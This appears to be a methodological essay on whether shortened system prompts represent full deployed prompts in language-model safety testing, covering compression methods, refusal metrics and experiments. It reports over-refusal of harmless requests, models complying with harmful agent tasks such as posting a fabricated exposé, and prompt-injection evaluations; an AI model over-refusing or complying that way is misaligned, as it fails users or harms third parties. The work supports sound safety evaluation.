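# Do Shortened System Prompts Give Representative Results in Language Model Safety Tests?

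## System prompts, guardrails and why testers shorten them

Most commercial chatbots are large language models running under a system prompt. This is a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation, meant to govern the model's answers throughout. Users normally don't see it. It contains safety rules, as well as descriptions of tools, formatting instructions and facts about the product.

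Safety testers send a model large sets of harmful and harmless requests and count each type of response. They often replace the full prompt used in the deployed product with a shortened prompt that keeps the safety rules and drops much of the rest. Their counts describe the product only if the model responds to the requests the same way under both prompts.

Refusals and content tags matter most here. A refusal declines a request, and an over-refusal declines a harmless one. A content tag is a fixed label that the model must attach to certain content so that software or a reader can act on it. The rules behind both are guardrails. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who study how reliably models obey system prompts, use that word for any specification of behaviour that a response can objectively pass or fail. Their definition includes an instruction to answer only in English but excludes an instruction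 to be humorous.

The model receives the system prompt as text, ahead of the user's messages. Developers train models to give it priority, but as Mu and colleagues point out, this priority is not programmed in directly and can fail. A written safety rule therefore works only through the model's processing of its whole input, including text unrelated to safety.

### What a deployed prompt contains

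Anthropic publishes the core prompts of its Claude chat apps. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) opens with the model's identity and product facts, such as which other apps exist and where to send questions about billing. It then gives long refusal rules on child safety, weapons, illegal drugs, malicious code and copyrighted work. Later parts cover legal and financial advice, tone, the use of bullet points, and the wellbeing of users in distress.

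Tool descriptions are largely missing from that page, though they make up the bulk of the text in most deployed prompts. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) sorted the words of 407 leaked, reconstructed or published system prompts by function in *Configuration, Not Conscience*. Tools and protocols took up 58.0% of the words, formatting and style 12.4%, memory and context 7.4%, safety policy 5.4%, and identity or persona 2.9%. These shares are rough because the sorting program agreed with a reference label on only 35 of 48 sampled passages, but the gap between tool text and safety text is too wide for that to matter much.

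Prompts have also grown. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial products, marking each instruction that protects users or works against them. From 2024 to 2025, the average length rose from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, and the average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15.0 to 38.4. The products differ between periods, which could inflate the trend, but the same rise appears within single product lines. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 26 protective instructions and Claude Opus 4.6 had 81. Protective instructions nevertheless became sparser. By these averages, a prompt held about 1.7 per thousand characters in 2024 and fewer than 1.3 at the end of 2025, so a typical safety rule now has more unrelated text around it.

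A small invented case shows what shortening does. Lantern is a story-writing assistant, and this is its full prompt:

> You are Lantern, a writing partner in the Lantern Stories app. You help adults draft and revise short fiction. The free plan allows 20 stories a month. Send billing questions to the Help page. Use save_draft(title, text) to store a story in the user's library and search_library(query) to find earlier drafts. Call save_draft after every finished story. Do not write a story that contains working instructions for making a weapon. Decline in one or two sentences and offer a different plot. If a story contains graphic violence, put the line CONTENT: VIOLENCE above the title. Begin every reply with the story's title in bold. Do not add notes, labels or comments before or after the story. Keep a warm, playful tone. Stay inside the story's world and never lecture the user.

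A tester interested in the refusal rule and the tagging rule might cut it to this:

> You help users write short fiction.
>
> Do not write a story that contains working instructions for making a weapon. Decline in one or two sentences and offer a different plot.
>
> If a story contains graphic violence, put the line CONTENT: VIOLENCE above the title.

The shortened prompt keeps both safety rules word for word but omits other instructions that could affect whether the model follows them. The full prompt tells the model to open with the title and add no labels, which conflicts with the rule to tag violent stories. It also forbids lecturing, which a model might take as a reason not to refuse. A model could therefore tag every violent story in the test but miss some in the app.

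### Why testers shorten it

Cost is the easiest reason to quantify. Models read text in tokens, which average about four characters in English. Suppose a test has 3,000 items and the tester runs each five times because a model's answers vary. The system prompt is then sent 15,000 times, which adds up to 225 million input tokens for a 15,000-token prompt, compared with 22.5 million for a 1,500-token prompt.

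Prompt caching can reduce this cost. The provider stores its processed version of a request's opening text and charges much less for that text when the next request begins with it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million ordinary input tokens, $10 per million tokens written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million for ordinary input and $0.10 for cache reads.

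| System prompt only, 15,000 calls | Full prompt (15,000 tokens) | Shortened prompt (1,500 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 225 million | 22.5 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, no caching | $1,800 | $180 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, with caching | about $45 | about $4.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with caching where possible | about $22.50 | $22.50 |

With caching, shortening the prompt saves nothing on Haiku 4.5, which caches only prompts of at least 4,096 tokens. The tester pays the ordinary rate for the short prompt and a tenth of that rate for the long one. On Fable 5.2, caching cuts the saving from $1,620 to about $40. Answers of 500 tokens each would cost $300 with either prompt, far more than the cached system prompt. Sending the calls as a batch halves the price of both input and output, and Anthropic lets testers combine this discount with caching. OpenAI caches by default on supported models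 and takes up to 95% off the price of reused tokens.

The discount applies only when the opening text matches exactly, and a standard cache entry expires after five minutes without use. If the cached part includes a timestamp that changes on each call, the tester is charged for a new cache write every time, and the full prompt on Fable 5.2 then costs $2,250, more than without caching. Still, for a tester who uses these services with a fixed prompt, cost is now a weak reason to shorten it. It is a stronger reason for someone running an open model on hardware without caching.

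Context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, have changed in a similar way. A long system prompt uses up space that the conversation needs, and *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) gives this as one reason to compress prompts. A 15,000-token prompt does not fit at all in a window of 8,000 tokens, but it fills only 1.5% of the million-token windows of recent Claude models.

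Secrecy is a harder obstacle to remove. Companies rarely disclose system prompts, partly, as Lin and colleagues note, to protect design choices and make the product harder to attack. Outside testers therefore have to use either a leaked copy, which may be outdated or incomplete, or whatever the company publishes. Anthropic is unusually open about its prompts, but what it publishes still has gaps. When Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt does not mention, the model described further blocks of instructions on memory, web search, file creation and other features. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but leaked files also suggest that the published prompts are incomplete. Patsakis and colleagues compared published and leaked prompts for five Claude models. The published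 prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, with safety policy making up 34.5% of the published text and 8.9% of the leaked text. Anyone who tests with the published text is therefore probably already using a shortened prompt with a much higher concentration of safety rules.

The last reason is scientific. A tester may want to isolate the guardrail so that a failure can be traced to that rule and not to a conflict between other instructions. Mu and colleagues built such a test from the prompt of a real adventure game. They added between 1 and 20 simple rules of the form "if this happens, output that text", triggered each rule with a prepared message and checked the answers by program. In every model they tried, pass rates fell towards zero as they added rules. Those models date from early 2025, so the pass rates reveal little about current ones. *Instruction Stacking Collapse*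 (2026) reports that stacking instructions still degrades performance, mostly through conflicts between particular pairs. Rewriting the prompt once recovered 11 percentage points for the weakest model and left strong models essentially unchanged, though the paper warns against concluding that strong models are immune. Isolating a rule gives a cleaner measurement of whether a model can apply it, but removes the competing instructions under which the model has to apply it in the product.

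### Four ways of shortening, and what each can lose

Deleting whole sections is the simplest method. The remaining text keeps its original wording, and the tester can list exactly what was removed. But deletion also removes any effect the deleted text had on the remaining rules, such as the clash in Lantern between the title instruction and the tag. Deleting tools can also change text that the tester never wrote, because Anthropic automatically adds its own system prompt (286 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5) when a developer supplies tools. *StateGate* (2026), a method for shortening the prompts of AI agents in separately measured steps, requires that a constraint removed from the prompt still take effect somewhere in the system. In a product, ordinary code might enforce it, but a bare test setup usually has no such code.

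Extracting the safety clauses goes further, since the tester keeps only the sentences that look like guardrails. Mu and colleagues had a model pick the guardrail clauses out of real prompts so that they could use them to generate user messages for training data. Extraction can miss safety rules that are not under a safety heading. An extract of only the refusal section of the Fable 5.1 prompt would omit the rule against giving information about bridges or medications to someone in distress, which is in the wellbeing section, and a rule against bullet points in refusals, which is in the formatting section.

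Summarising replaces the original wording, usually with the help of another model. *Cmprsr* (2025) contains a typical instruction, which tells the compressing model to cut the prompt to the "absolute bare minimum" without losing important information. The model has to judge what is important, and it can easily drop exceptions. For example, the Fable 5.1 prompt rules out dosing advice for illegal drugs but calls for information about overdose signs and dangerous interactions. A summary that read "refuse questions about illegal drugs" would lose that exception and cause over-refusals.

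Automatic token-level compressors, such as LLMLingua-2, delete the individual words that carry the least information by some statistical measure. Deleting "not" from Lantern's refusal rule, for example, would reverse the rule. *CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) says that these tools "can discard task-critical instructions" because they do not treat an instruction as a unit, and it presents a compressor that edits whole sections and rules instead. Its benchmarks are classification and reasoning tasks, so this is more a warning about the method than a measurement of lost refusals.

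Other compressors turn text into a few vectors, lists of numbers that the model reads in place of words. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, found that this can weaken refusals even when the vectors preserve the meaning. With compressed requests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 37% of harmful prompts instead of 96%, and one version of Mistral 7B refused 11% instead of 63%. They argue that the compressor learns only to reconstruct content, and that its vectors no longer trigger strongly enough the pattern of activity inside the model that refusal depends on. They compressed the user's request, not the system prompt, and used small open models, so the figures do not carry over to shortened system prompts. The results do show that preserving a text's meaning does not guarantee the same refusals.

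*Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* reports a more favourable result, in which one learned token replaces a prompt of up to 3,000 tokens and keeps over 98% of its effect on behaviour. But if a refusal rule applies in only one conversation out of a hundred, the model could lose it completely while barely changing the average. According to *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025), research on prompt compression has mostly optimised accuracy on tasks such as question answering, without checking separately whether the model still obeys its constraints.

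### Trained refusals and prompted behaviour

The effect of shortening a system prompt depends on where the model's behaviour comes from. Developers train some refusals into the model, while others exist only because of a line in the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, staff who find harmful outputs can change the training or adjust the system prompts of deployed models. Lin and colleagues found that only around 60% of the products they audited had any instruction on handling unsafe requests. Without such an instruction, refusals have to come from the model's training or from other parts of the product, such as filters.

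Lantern's two rules differ in this way. Many models would refuse to give working weapon instructions even without a system prompt, so shortening the prompt may barely change that behavior. But no model would print CONTENT: VIOLENCE above a story unless the prompt told it to, so the tag would disappear if shortening removed that instruction.

The wording of a prompt does not settle whether a behaviour comes from training or from the prompt. Willison noticed that a long rule against reproducing song lyrics was new in the Fable 5.1 prompt. This suggests that training alone did not do as much as Anthropic wanted, but the model may have refused many such requests before the rule was added. Testers can find out by running the same items with no system prompt. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 weapon requests with no system prompt, 96 with the full prompt and 92 with the shortened one. The full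 prompt added six refusals and the shortened prompt added two, so the shortened prompt had only a third of the full prompt's effect, even though their refusal rates differ by just four points.

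## What it means for a shortened prompt to be representative

Whether a four-point gap in refusals matters depends on what the tester wants to claim. The gap may be acceptable for someone reporting only an approximate refusal rate, but too large for someone measuring how much the system prompt contributes to refusals.

### The definition

A shortened prompt is representative of a full prompt, for a given model, behaviour and set of requests, if the two prompts produce the behaviour at rates that differ by no more than a stated margin:

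|R_short − R_full| ≤ margin

R is the rate over many runs, because a single run includes random variation. The model version, sampling settings and method of judging answers stay the same, so only the prompt differs. This comparison does not show whether the full prompt behaves in a test as it does in the product, with its filters and memory. Similar meaning is also not enough to make a shortened prompt representative, as the compressed requests of Nguyen and Lin showed.

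The definition names a behaviour because a shortened prompt can be representative for one behaviour but not another. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests whether a model with a narrow job declines requests outside that job. In one experiment, it split a system prompt into eight paragraphs and added them back one at a time. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on requests within its job stayed between about 96% and 99%. Its refusal rate on off-topic requests was 18.4% with the first paragraph alone, 74.6% with six paragraphs and 70.7% with all eight. With a five-point margin, the six-paragraph prompt is representative for both behaviours. The one-paragraph prompt is representative for accuracy, but its off-topic refusal rate is 52 points too low.

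The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results, since almost any gap can look small afterwards. People often skip this step. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (one made smaller to reduce running costs) performs as well as the original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance. The tester also has to choose the size of the margin carefully when rates are high. If refusals of harmful requests fall from 98% to 95%, the gap is only three points, but the model now answers two and a half times as many harmful requests.

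### Four claims of different strength

Equal overall rates are enough for a tester who only wants to report how often the product refuses. They are not enough for a tester who wants to find the particular requests that the product handles badly. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests under each prompt and gets these results:

| | Shortened prompt: refuses | Shortened prompt: complies | Total |
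|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt: refuses | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Full prompt: complies | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Both prompts give a refusal rate of 80%, but the model's decision differs on 24 requests. The model answers 20 harmful requests under the full prompt, but only 8 of those under the shortened prompt. It also answers 12 harmful requests under the shortened prompt that it refuses under the full one.

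The difference between two prompts' overall rates cannot exceed the share of requests on which the model's decision changes, so if few decisions change, the rates must be similar. Rates can also be similar when many decisions change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Measurements suggest that the share of changed decisions is usually larger than the difference in rates. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) tested three small open models with 15 personas in the system prompt and compared each with a baseline without a persona. For Qwen3.5-4B, the refusal rate on harmful requests moved by 4.5 points on average, while 9.1% of individual decisions changed. Cao varied the persona rather than the length of the prompt.

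Unrelated text has a similar effect on ordinary questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words between the system message and the question. GPT-5.4's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell by 0.8 points, but its accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 6.2 points, after a correction for random variation. Singh's data on compressed models include 145 comparisons with identical accuracy before and after compression. In 128 of them, the model got different items right. Both results concern correct answers, so they show that averages can hide flips on individual items, but not how many refusals would flip.

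A model's response to a request can change even when the prompt stays the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, repeating each with five random seeds. Responses were labeled as refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 1.0, which allows considerable randomness in word choice, between 12.6% and 23.6% of requests received more than one label. At temperature 0, which removes most of that randomness, the range was still 4.9% to 12.0%.

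To claim that two prompts give the same results request by request, a tester should compare each request's probability of refusal under both, which takes repeated runs. If a model refuses a request nine times out of ten under both prompts, a single run of each will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The tester can measure this background disagreement by running the full prompt twice and comparing the results. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) measured it for a labelling task similar to content tagging. Alternative setups with similar accuracy disagreed with the reference setup on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels, compared with 2.78% for unchanged repeats.

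A tester choosing between models may care only that the shortened prompt ranks them in the same order as the full prompt. If the shortened prompt lowers every model's refusal rate by 20 points, the ranking stays the same. But the ranking can change even when each model's rates under the two prompts agree to within three points, because models at 90% and 91% could swap places.

Models in the middle of a ranking are the most likely to swap places. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under 12 wordings of the instructions given to the judge, the model that scores the answers. On average, two wordings gave the same order for about 94% of model pairs. The safest and least safe models kept their places, and the reversals were concentrated among the four in between. That experiment did not vary the system prompt, but Weidener, Brkić and colleagues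 (2026) did in *RefusalBench*, which tested five models on 36 protein-design requests. With no system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6% of the time and Amazon Nova Pro never refused. With a prompt that told the model to decline anything that could plausibly help someone make a harmful biological agent, Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 80.6% and Nova Pro rose to 86.7%, overtaking it.

A developer who wants to predict the effect of a new safety rule needs something else again. Adding the rule must change the refusal rate by about the same amount under both prompts:

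|(R_short with rule − R_short) − (R_full with rule − R_full)| ≤ margin

Suppose the developer of Lantern, the invented story-writing assistant, drafts a rule against stories that contain working drug recipes. Before the change, the model refuses 60% of requests for such stories under both prompts. The rule raises this to 95% under the shortened prompt but only to 75% under the full one, where the instruction never to lecture the user works against it. The gain is 35 points in the test but only 15 in the product, even though the refusal rates were the same before the change. To show that the shortened prompt predicts a rule's effect under the full one, a tester has to add the rule to both prompts and compare the results.

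### Separating caution from discrimination

All these comparisons can mislead if the test contains only harmful requests. A model may refuse more of them because it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it refuses more requests of every kind. Signal detection theory provides a way to separate these two explanations.

Signal detection theory treats each request as if it produced a score for how harmful it appears. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The model refuses whenever the score passes a threshold, so its refusals depend on how far apart the groups are and where the threshold lies. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give the example of juries. Instructions about what reasonable doubt means affect jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell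 guilty defendants from innocent ones.

Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and FA, for false alarms, the refusal rate on harmless ones. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A rate of 0.5 gives z = 0, a rate of 0.9 gives 1.28 and a rate of 0.1 gives −1.28. The two measures are:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

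c = −(1/2)[z(H) + z(FA)]

Discriminability, d', is the distance, in standard deviations, between the averages of the two groups. A value of 0 means the model refuses harmful and harmless requests at the same rate. The response criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the groups. A lower c means the model refuses more.

| | Full prompt | Shortened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| H (harmful requests refused) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
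| FA (harmless requests refused) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| z(FA) | −1.28 | −0.88 |
| d' | 2.56 | 2.52 |
| c | 0 | −0.38 |

In this example, the shortened prompt leaves discriminability almost unchanged but makes the model more likely to refuse. A test with only harmful requests would show correct refusals improving from 90% to 95%, but not the near doubling of over-refusals. The number of refusals added of each kind depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, the shortened prompt produces 5 more correct refusals and 891 more over-refusals. If the over-refusal rate (FA) had stayed at 0.10 while the correct-refusal rate (H) rose to 0.95, d' would have risen to 2.93, a real gain in discriminability.

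The two measures contain the same information as H and FA, since each pair can be calculated from the other, but they are useful for diagnosing a mismatch. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) found that changing the system prompt mainly affects c, which is a good reason to include harmless requests whenever comparing prompts.

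The formulas assume that scores in both groups follow normal curves with equal spread. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, this assumption can't be tested with yes-or-no decisions, and if it is wrong, changing only the threshold can change d'. Because d' also depends on how difficult the requests are, both prompts need to be tested on the same set. The formulas also divide responses only into refusals and non-refusals, so a clarifying question or a safe alternative counts the same as full compliance.

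### Refusing everything, ceilings and mixed categories

A model that refuses every request under both prompts satisfies the definition, as it should, because results under the shortened prompt correctly predict that the model will refuse. But we learn little else from the match. The refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, H and FA, are both 1, so their z-scores are infinite, and most researchers set d' to 0 by convention. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each count of requests. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, it gives d' = 0 and c = −2.58, which means the model is extremely cautious and does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

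In the main RefusalBench test, Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of requests in the riskiest group and 91.5% of those about harmless human proteins. Treating the riskiest group as harmful gives a d', a measure of how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, of about 0.3. Grok 4.20 refused fewer of the risky requests, 81.7%, but only 3.0% of the harmless ones, for a d' of about 2.8. If a shortened prompt matched Kimi's refusals, that would be almost no evidence that it could match Grok's.

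A similar problem arises when a benchmark is too easy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its observed ceiling and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined four datasets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public comparison of models. On three of the four datasets, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item.

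When a model already refuses almost every time, a large change in its caution barely changes its refusal rate. The shift of 0.38 in the worked example would raise a refusal rate of 50% to 65%, but a rate of 99% only to 99.7%. Sample size also matters, because a model that refuses 60 times out of 60 could still have a true refusal rate of 94%.

In the prompt comparison by Weidener and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 refused every request in the two riskier groups under all the system prompts tried, including none at all. A tester who used only those requests could think the prompts were interchangeable and miss that Sonnet's refusal rate on the harmless group ranged from 41.7% to 61.7% across prompts. Most of the two models' refusals came from a content filter in Anthropic's service, so the system prompt may have had little chance to affect responses to the risky requests.

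The same confusion can occur at the bottom of a scale. Zhang and colleagues warn that GPT-4.1 looked stable on one very hard test partly because it answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly to begin with. To detect an effect of shortening, a tester needs requests that the model sometimes refuses. Results for these requests also vary the most between runs, so they need more repeats.

An overall refusal rate can also combine categories that behave differently. Suppose a test has 160 requests about violence and 40 for dangerous medical advice. The model refuses 144 of the violence requests under both prompts. It refuses 28 of the medical requests under the full prompt but only 18 under the shortened one, because the tester deleted a wellbeing section that contained the rule on medications. The overall rates are 86% and 81%, which is within a five-point margin, but the medical rates are 70%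 and 45%. The shortened prompt is representative for violence but not for medical advice, so the tester should use it only for the violence requests.

Evidence from existing benchmarks supports judging categories separately. Stewart and colleagues analyzed the results of 81 language models on 398 items from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Statistical models with separate tendencies to refuse direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text predicted unseen results better than any with a single tendency to refuse. Categories also differ in stability. Larsen classed 89% of copyright requests as unstable but none of the 15 self-harm requests, though he sorted the requests by keyword, which is a rough method.

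### When a known bound is enough

A shortened prompt can give a lower bound on the refusal rate under the full prompt, even if the two rates differ widely. If the model refuses fewer harmful requests under the shortened prompt than under the full one, and it refuses 97% in the test, then it refuses at least 97% under the full prompt. The tester needs evidence that the model does refuse less often under the shortened prompt.

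The direction of a system prompt's effect is hard to guess from its wording. One of the prompts in RefusalBench told the model that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work, which should have reduced refusals. On harmless requests, Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of the time with this prompt and 41.7% with no system prompt. Opus 4.7 refused 100% of the time with the prompt and 83.3% without it. Each figure comes from 12 requests run five times, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but neither model showed the expected decrease.

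A shortened prompt that gives a cautious bound on one error usually understates the other. In the worked example, the shortened prompt is stricter than the full one, so its 19% over-refusal rate is a safe upper limit, but its 95% correct-refusal rate overstates the protection against harmful requests. A laxer prompt has the opposite problem. A single shortened prompt would be cautious about both errors only if it produced fewer correct refusals and more over-refusals than the full prompt, and so had a lower d'. Testers can instead use two shortened prompts, one stricter and one laxer than the full prompt, and report the range between their results.

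Tagging needs a separate check. Lantern's shortened prompt leaves out the instruction against labels, so the tagging rate measured with it is probably only an upper limit on the product's rate. An upper limit doesn't help a tester show that at least 95% of violent stories carry the tag.

A bound on the overall rate does not cover individual requests either. The model could refuse more often under the full prompt and still answer a dangerous request that it refused under the shortened one. If the claim is that no request in the set obtains weapon instructions, then whenever the model refuses a request under the shortened prompt, it must also refuse it under the full prompt. In the table of 100 requests, the cell for "full prompt complies, shortened prompt refuses" would have to contain 0 instead of 12. A bound also does not establish which of two models refuses more. If one refuses at least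 80% of harmful requests and another at least 85%, the first could still refuse more.

A tester who uses the refusal rate under a shortened prompt as a bound on the rate under the full prompt has to run a sample of requests under the full prompt too. The sample should show which rate is higher for each model and category, separately for harmful and harmless requests. It should also show the size of the gap, because knowing that a product refuses at least 40% of requests is of little use if it actually refuses 95%. An outside tester who cannot obtain the full prompt cannot make this check.

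## Surrounding instructions that change refusals

A tester with access to the full prompt can measure how much shortening it changes the results, but a long prompt can be cut in hundreds of ways, too many to test. Experiments on system prompts give some idea of which cuts matter. Most of the experiments in this section added an instruction to a short test prompt, or swapped one instruction for another, and measured what changed. None shortened a real product's prompt, so using them to predict the effect of a deletion assumes that removing an instruction roughly undoes the effect of adding it.

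### General safety priorities

Many system prompts tell the model in general terms to put safety first. To test the effect of such priorities, Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 short system prompts. The prompts fall into eight families, each with a different priority: answer directly, refuse unsafe requests, ask when the request is unclear, rely on sufficient evidence, obey higher-ranking instructions, ignore instructions inside quoted text, offer limited safe help, or treat harmful text as material to analyse. Each family has three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level.

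Thirteen models answered the same requests under every prompt. For the ten open-weight models, the refusal analysis used 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). *XSTEST* contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and dangerous questions that resemble them.

The priority named in the prompt mainly changed the response criterion, c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily. Prompt family had a partial eta squared of .286 for c, so it explained 28.6% of the variation that the model and the clarity level did not account for. For discriminability, d', it was only .080. Average c was lowest under refusal-first prompts (0.302) and highest under answer-first prompts (0.553). All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal-first prompts.

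If c rose from 0.302 to 0.553, a model with a d' of 2.37, about the average in the experiment, would refuse 74% of unsafe requests instead of 81%, and 4% of safe ones instead of 7%. A tester who deletes a general safety priority should therefore expect fewer refusals of both safe and unsafe requests. Tests in 2023 had already shown that safety text also causes over-refusal. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it.

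The effect on d' was small on average but may be larger for an individual model, so a shortened prompt that works for one model may fail for another. Most differences in d' between families were not statistically significant, and their direction varied from model to model. Differences between models were far larger than differences between prompts, with a partial eta squared above .9 for both measures.

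There is also less evidence for the models that matter most to testers today. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 of the XSTest requests. When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, only eight of which were unsafe, prompt family still affected c (.215) more than d' (.060). This supports the general pattern, but with so few unsafe requests, it is weak evidence about any one frontier model.

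A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses without seeing the requests. One human rater checked 105 responses from the three frontier models and agreed with the final label on 72. Agreement was good for refusals (18 of 21) and poor for safe help, meaning a limited answer or a safe alternative (5 of 27). In six cases Llama classified safe help as a refusal. The refusal counts are therefore usable, but somewhat less reliable for responses that decline one thing and offer another.

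### Strong models and added safety text

Other experiments suggest that safety instructions make little difference to strong models. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, ran six models as agents on 580 office and customer-service tasks, with and without safety instructions in the system prompt. The instructions raised the overall score by 0.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, and lowered it by 0.3 for GPT-5.2 Pro. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.5 points.

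However, that score is a poor measure of refusals. It counts a task as correct if the agent makes the right tool calls and gives an accurate answer, and more than two thirds of the tasks contained no trap. A model could become much more willing to refuse harmful requests without changing this score. Also, most of the team works for Vectara, which sells an agent platform, and the paper compares the safety instructions with guardrails that the team built.

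Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, measured unsafe responses directly. Their wrapper gives a chat model a safety prompt, adds guidance when a request matches keyword patterns for risk, marks outside documents as data, and can replace a dangerous answer with a refusal. In an early round, the wrapper seemed to make GPT-5.3-Codex slightly less safe, with unsafe responses to 5.4% of attacks, compared with 4.5% without it.

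The team then found that the judge had wrongly counted some summaries as obeying an instruction hidden in a document when they only mentioned it. With a corrected judge and 290 new items, the unsafe rate was 1.9% with the wrapper and 2.3% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment is not good evidence that the wrapper made this model safer or less safe overall.

Khan and colleagues later tested six models and found a clearer pattern, with the wrapper significantly lowering the unsafe rate only for the two models that did worst without it. The rate fell from 12.9% to 7.1% for MAI Code 1.1 Flash and from 10.2% to 3.6% for Gemma 4 31B. Two significant results among 18 uncorrected tests are each weak evidence, but it makes sense that safety text would help most where a model's own training leaves the most room for improvement.

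One of the team's redesigns suggests that testers can't drop the safety text, even for strong models. It gave the model a two-sentence prompt when the keyword patterns found nothing suspicious in a request, and the full safety prompt otherwise. On the development set, GPT-5.3-Codex's unsafe responses rose from two to eight. The model carried out harmful tool tasks that it had refused under the full prompt, such as posting a fabricated exposé about a company.

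This is the most direct test of shortening among these experiments, but the redesign also added new harm categories and removed one of the helpfulness instructions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. The development set was also small, with only about 20 items per benchmark. Still, the same model refused nearly all direct requests for harmful text without any wrapper, so a tester who tried the two-sentence prompt only on such requests could easily have missed the problem.

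### Rules for doubtful cases

Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment uses safety rules at three levels of clarity. A vague rule might state only a goal, such as not helping with unsafe requests. An explicit rule describes which requests to refuse, and the most detailed rule also tells the model what to do when it is unsure.

Average c fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with fallbacks. Twelve of the 13 models followed this pattern. For the model with a d' of 2.37, going from vague to fallback would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 75% to 79%, and refusals of safe requests from 4.5% to 6%. Clarity had no significant effect on d', so the extra detail made models more cautious without reliably making them better at telling safe and unsafe requests apart.

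This is surprising because the fallbacks mostly tell the model to ask a question, answer the safe part or follow the higher-ranking instruction. One of the refusal-first fallbacks even warns against refusing harmless analysis of unsafe content. The experiment therefore didn't test deleting a flat rule to refuse when in doubt, which would presumably have a larger effect. The detailed prompts were also longer than the vague ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of clarity from the effect of length.

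The main risk for testers here is summarising the prompt. A summary that replaces a rule and its conditions with a general call for caution makes the prompt less explicit, which should reduce refusals on average. But a summary that drops an exception, like the one for overdose signs in the Fable 5.1 prompt, should increase refusals of harmless requests. A tester has to check which details were dropped to guess whether refusals will rise or fall.

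Some of these changes do not appear in a refusal rate, because clarifying questions count as non-refusals. Prompts that told the model to ask when a request was unclear raised clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4% of responses. If a shortened prompt drops that instruction, the model might answer harmful requests that it would have questioned in the product, without any change in its refusal rate.

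### Helpfulness instructions

Testers who extract the safety clauses from a prompt usually omit its instructions to be helpful, which also affect refusals. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, the answer-first prompts produced the fewest refusals of any prompt family, although the more explicit versions of these prompts still told the model to decline clearly unsafe requests.

Khan and colleagues show how such an instruction can weaken a safety rule. To stop Claude Haiku 4.5 from refusing harmless agent tasks, an early version of their prompt listed serious harms and told the model not to refuse other requests on general legal grounds. Haiku had refused every harmful request in three of the benchmarks without a wrapper, but it complied with 2.7% of them under this prompt. All of these were either political misinformation or unlicensed professional advice presented as fiction. The list of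 serious harms did not include misinformation, and the model seems to have treated the omission as permission.

GPT-5.3-Codex had no over-refusal to fix on the same test, and its rate of harmful compliance rose from 1.3% to 10.7%. The paired comparison across all items was not statistically significant, but the rise appeared on every benchmark of harmful requests. When a prompt lists harms to refuse and permits everything else, a tester who shortens the list but keeps the permission may widen what the prompt allows without noticing.

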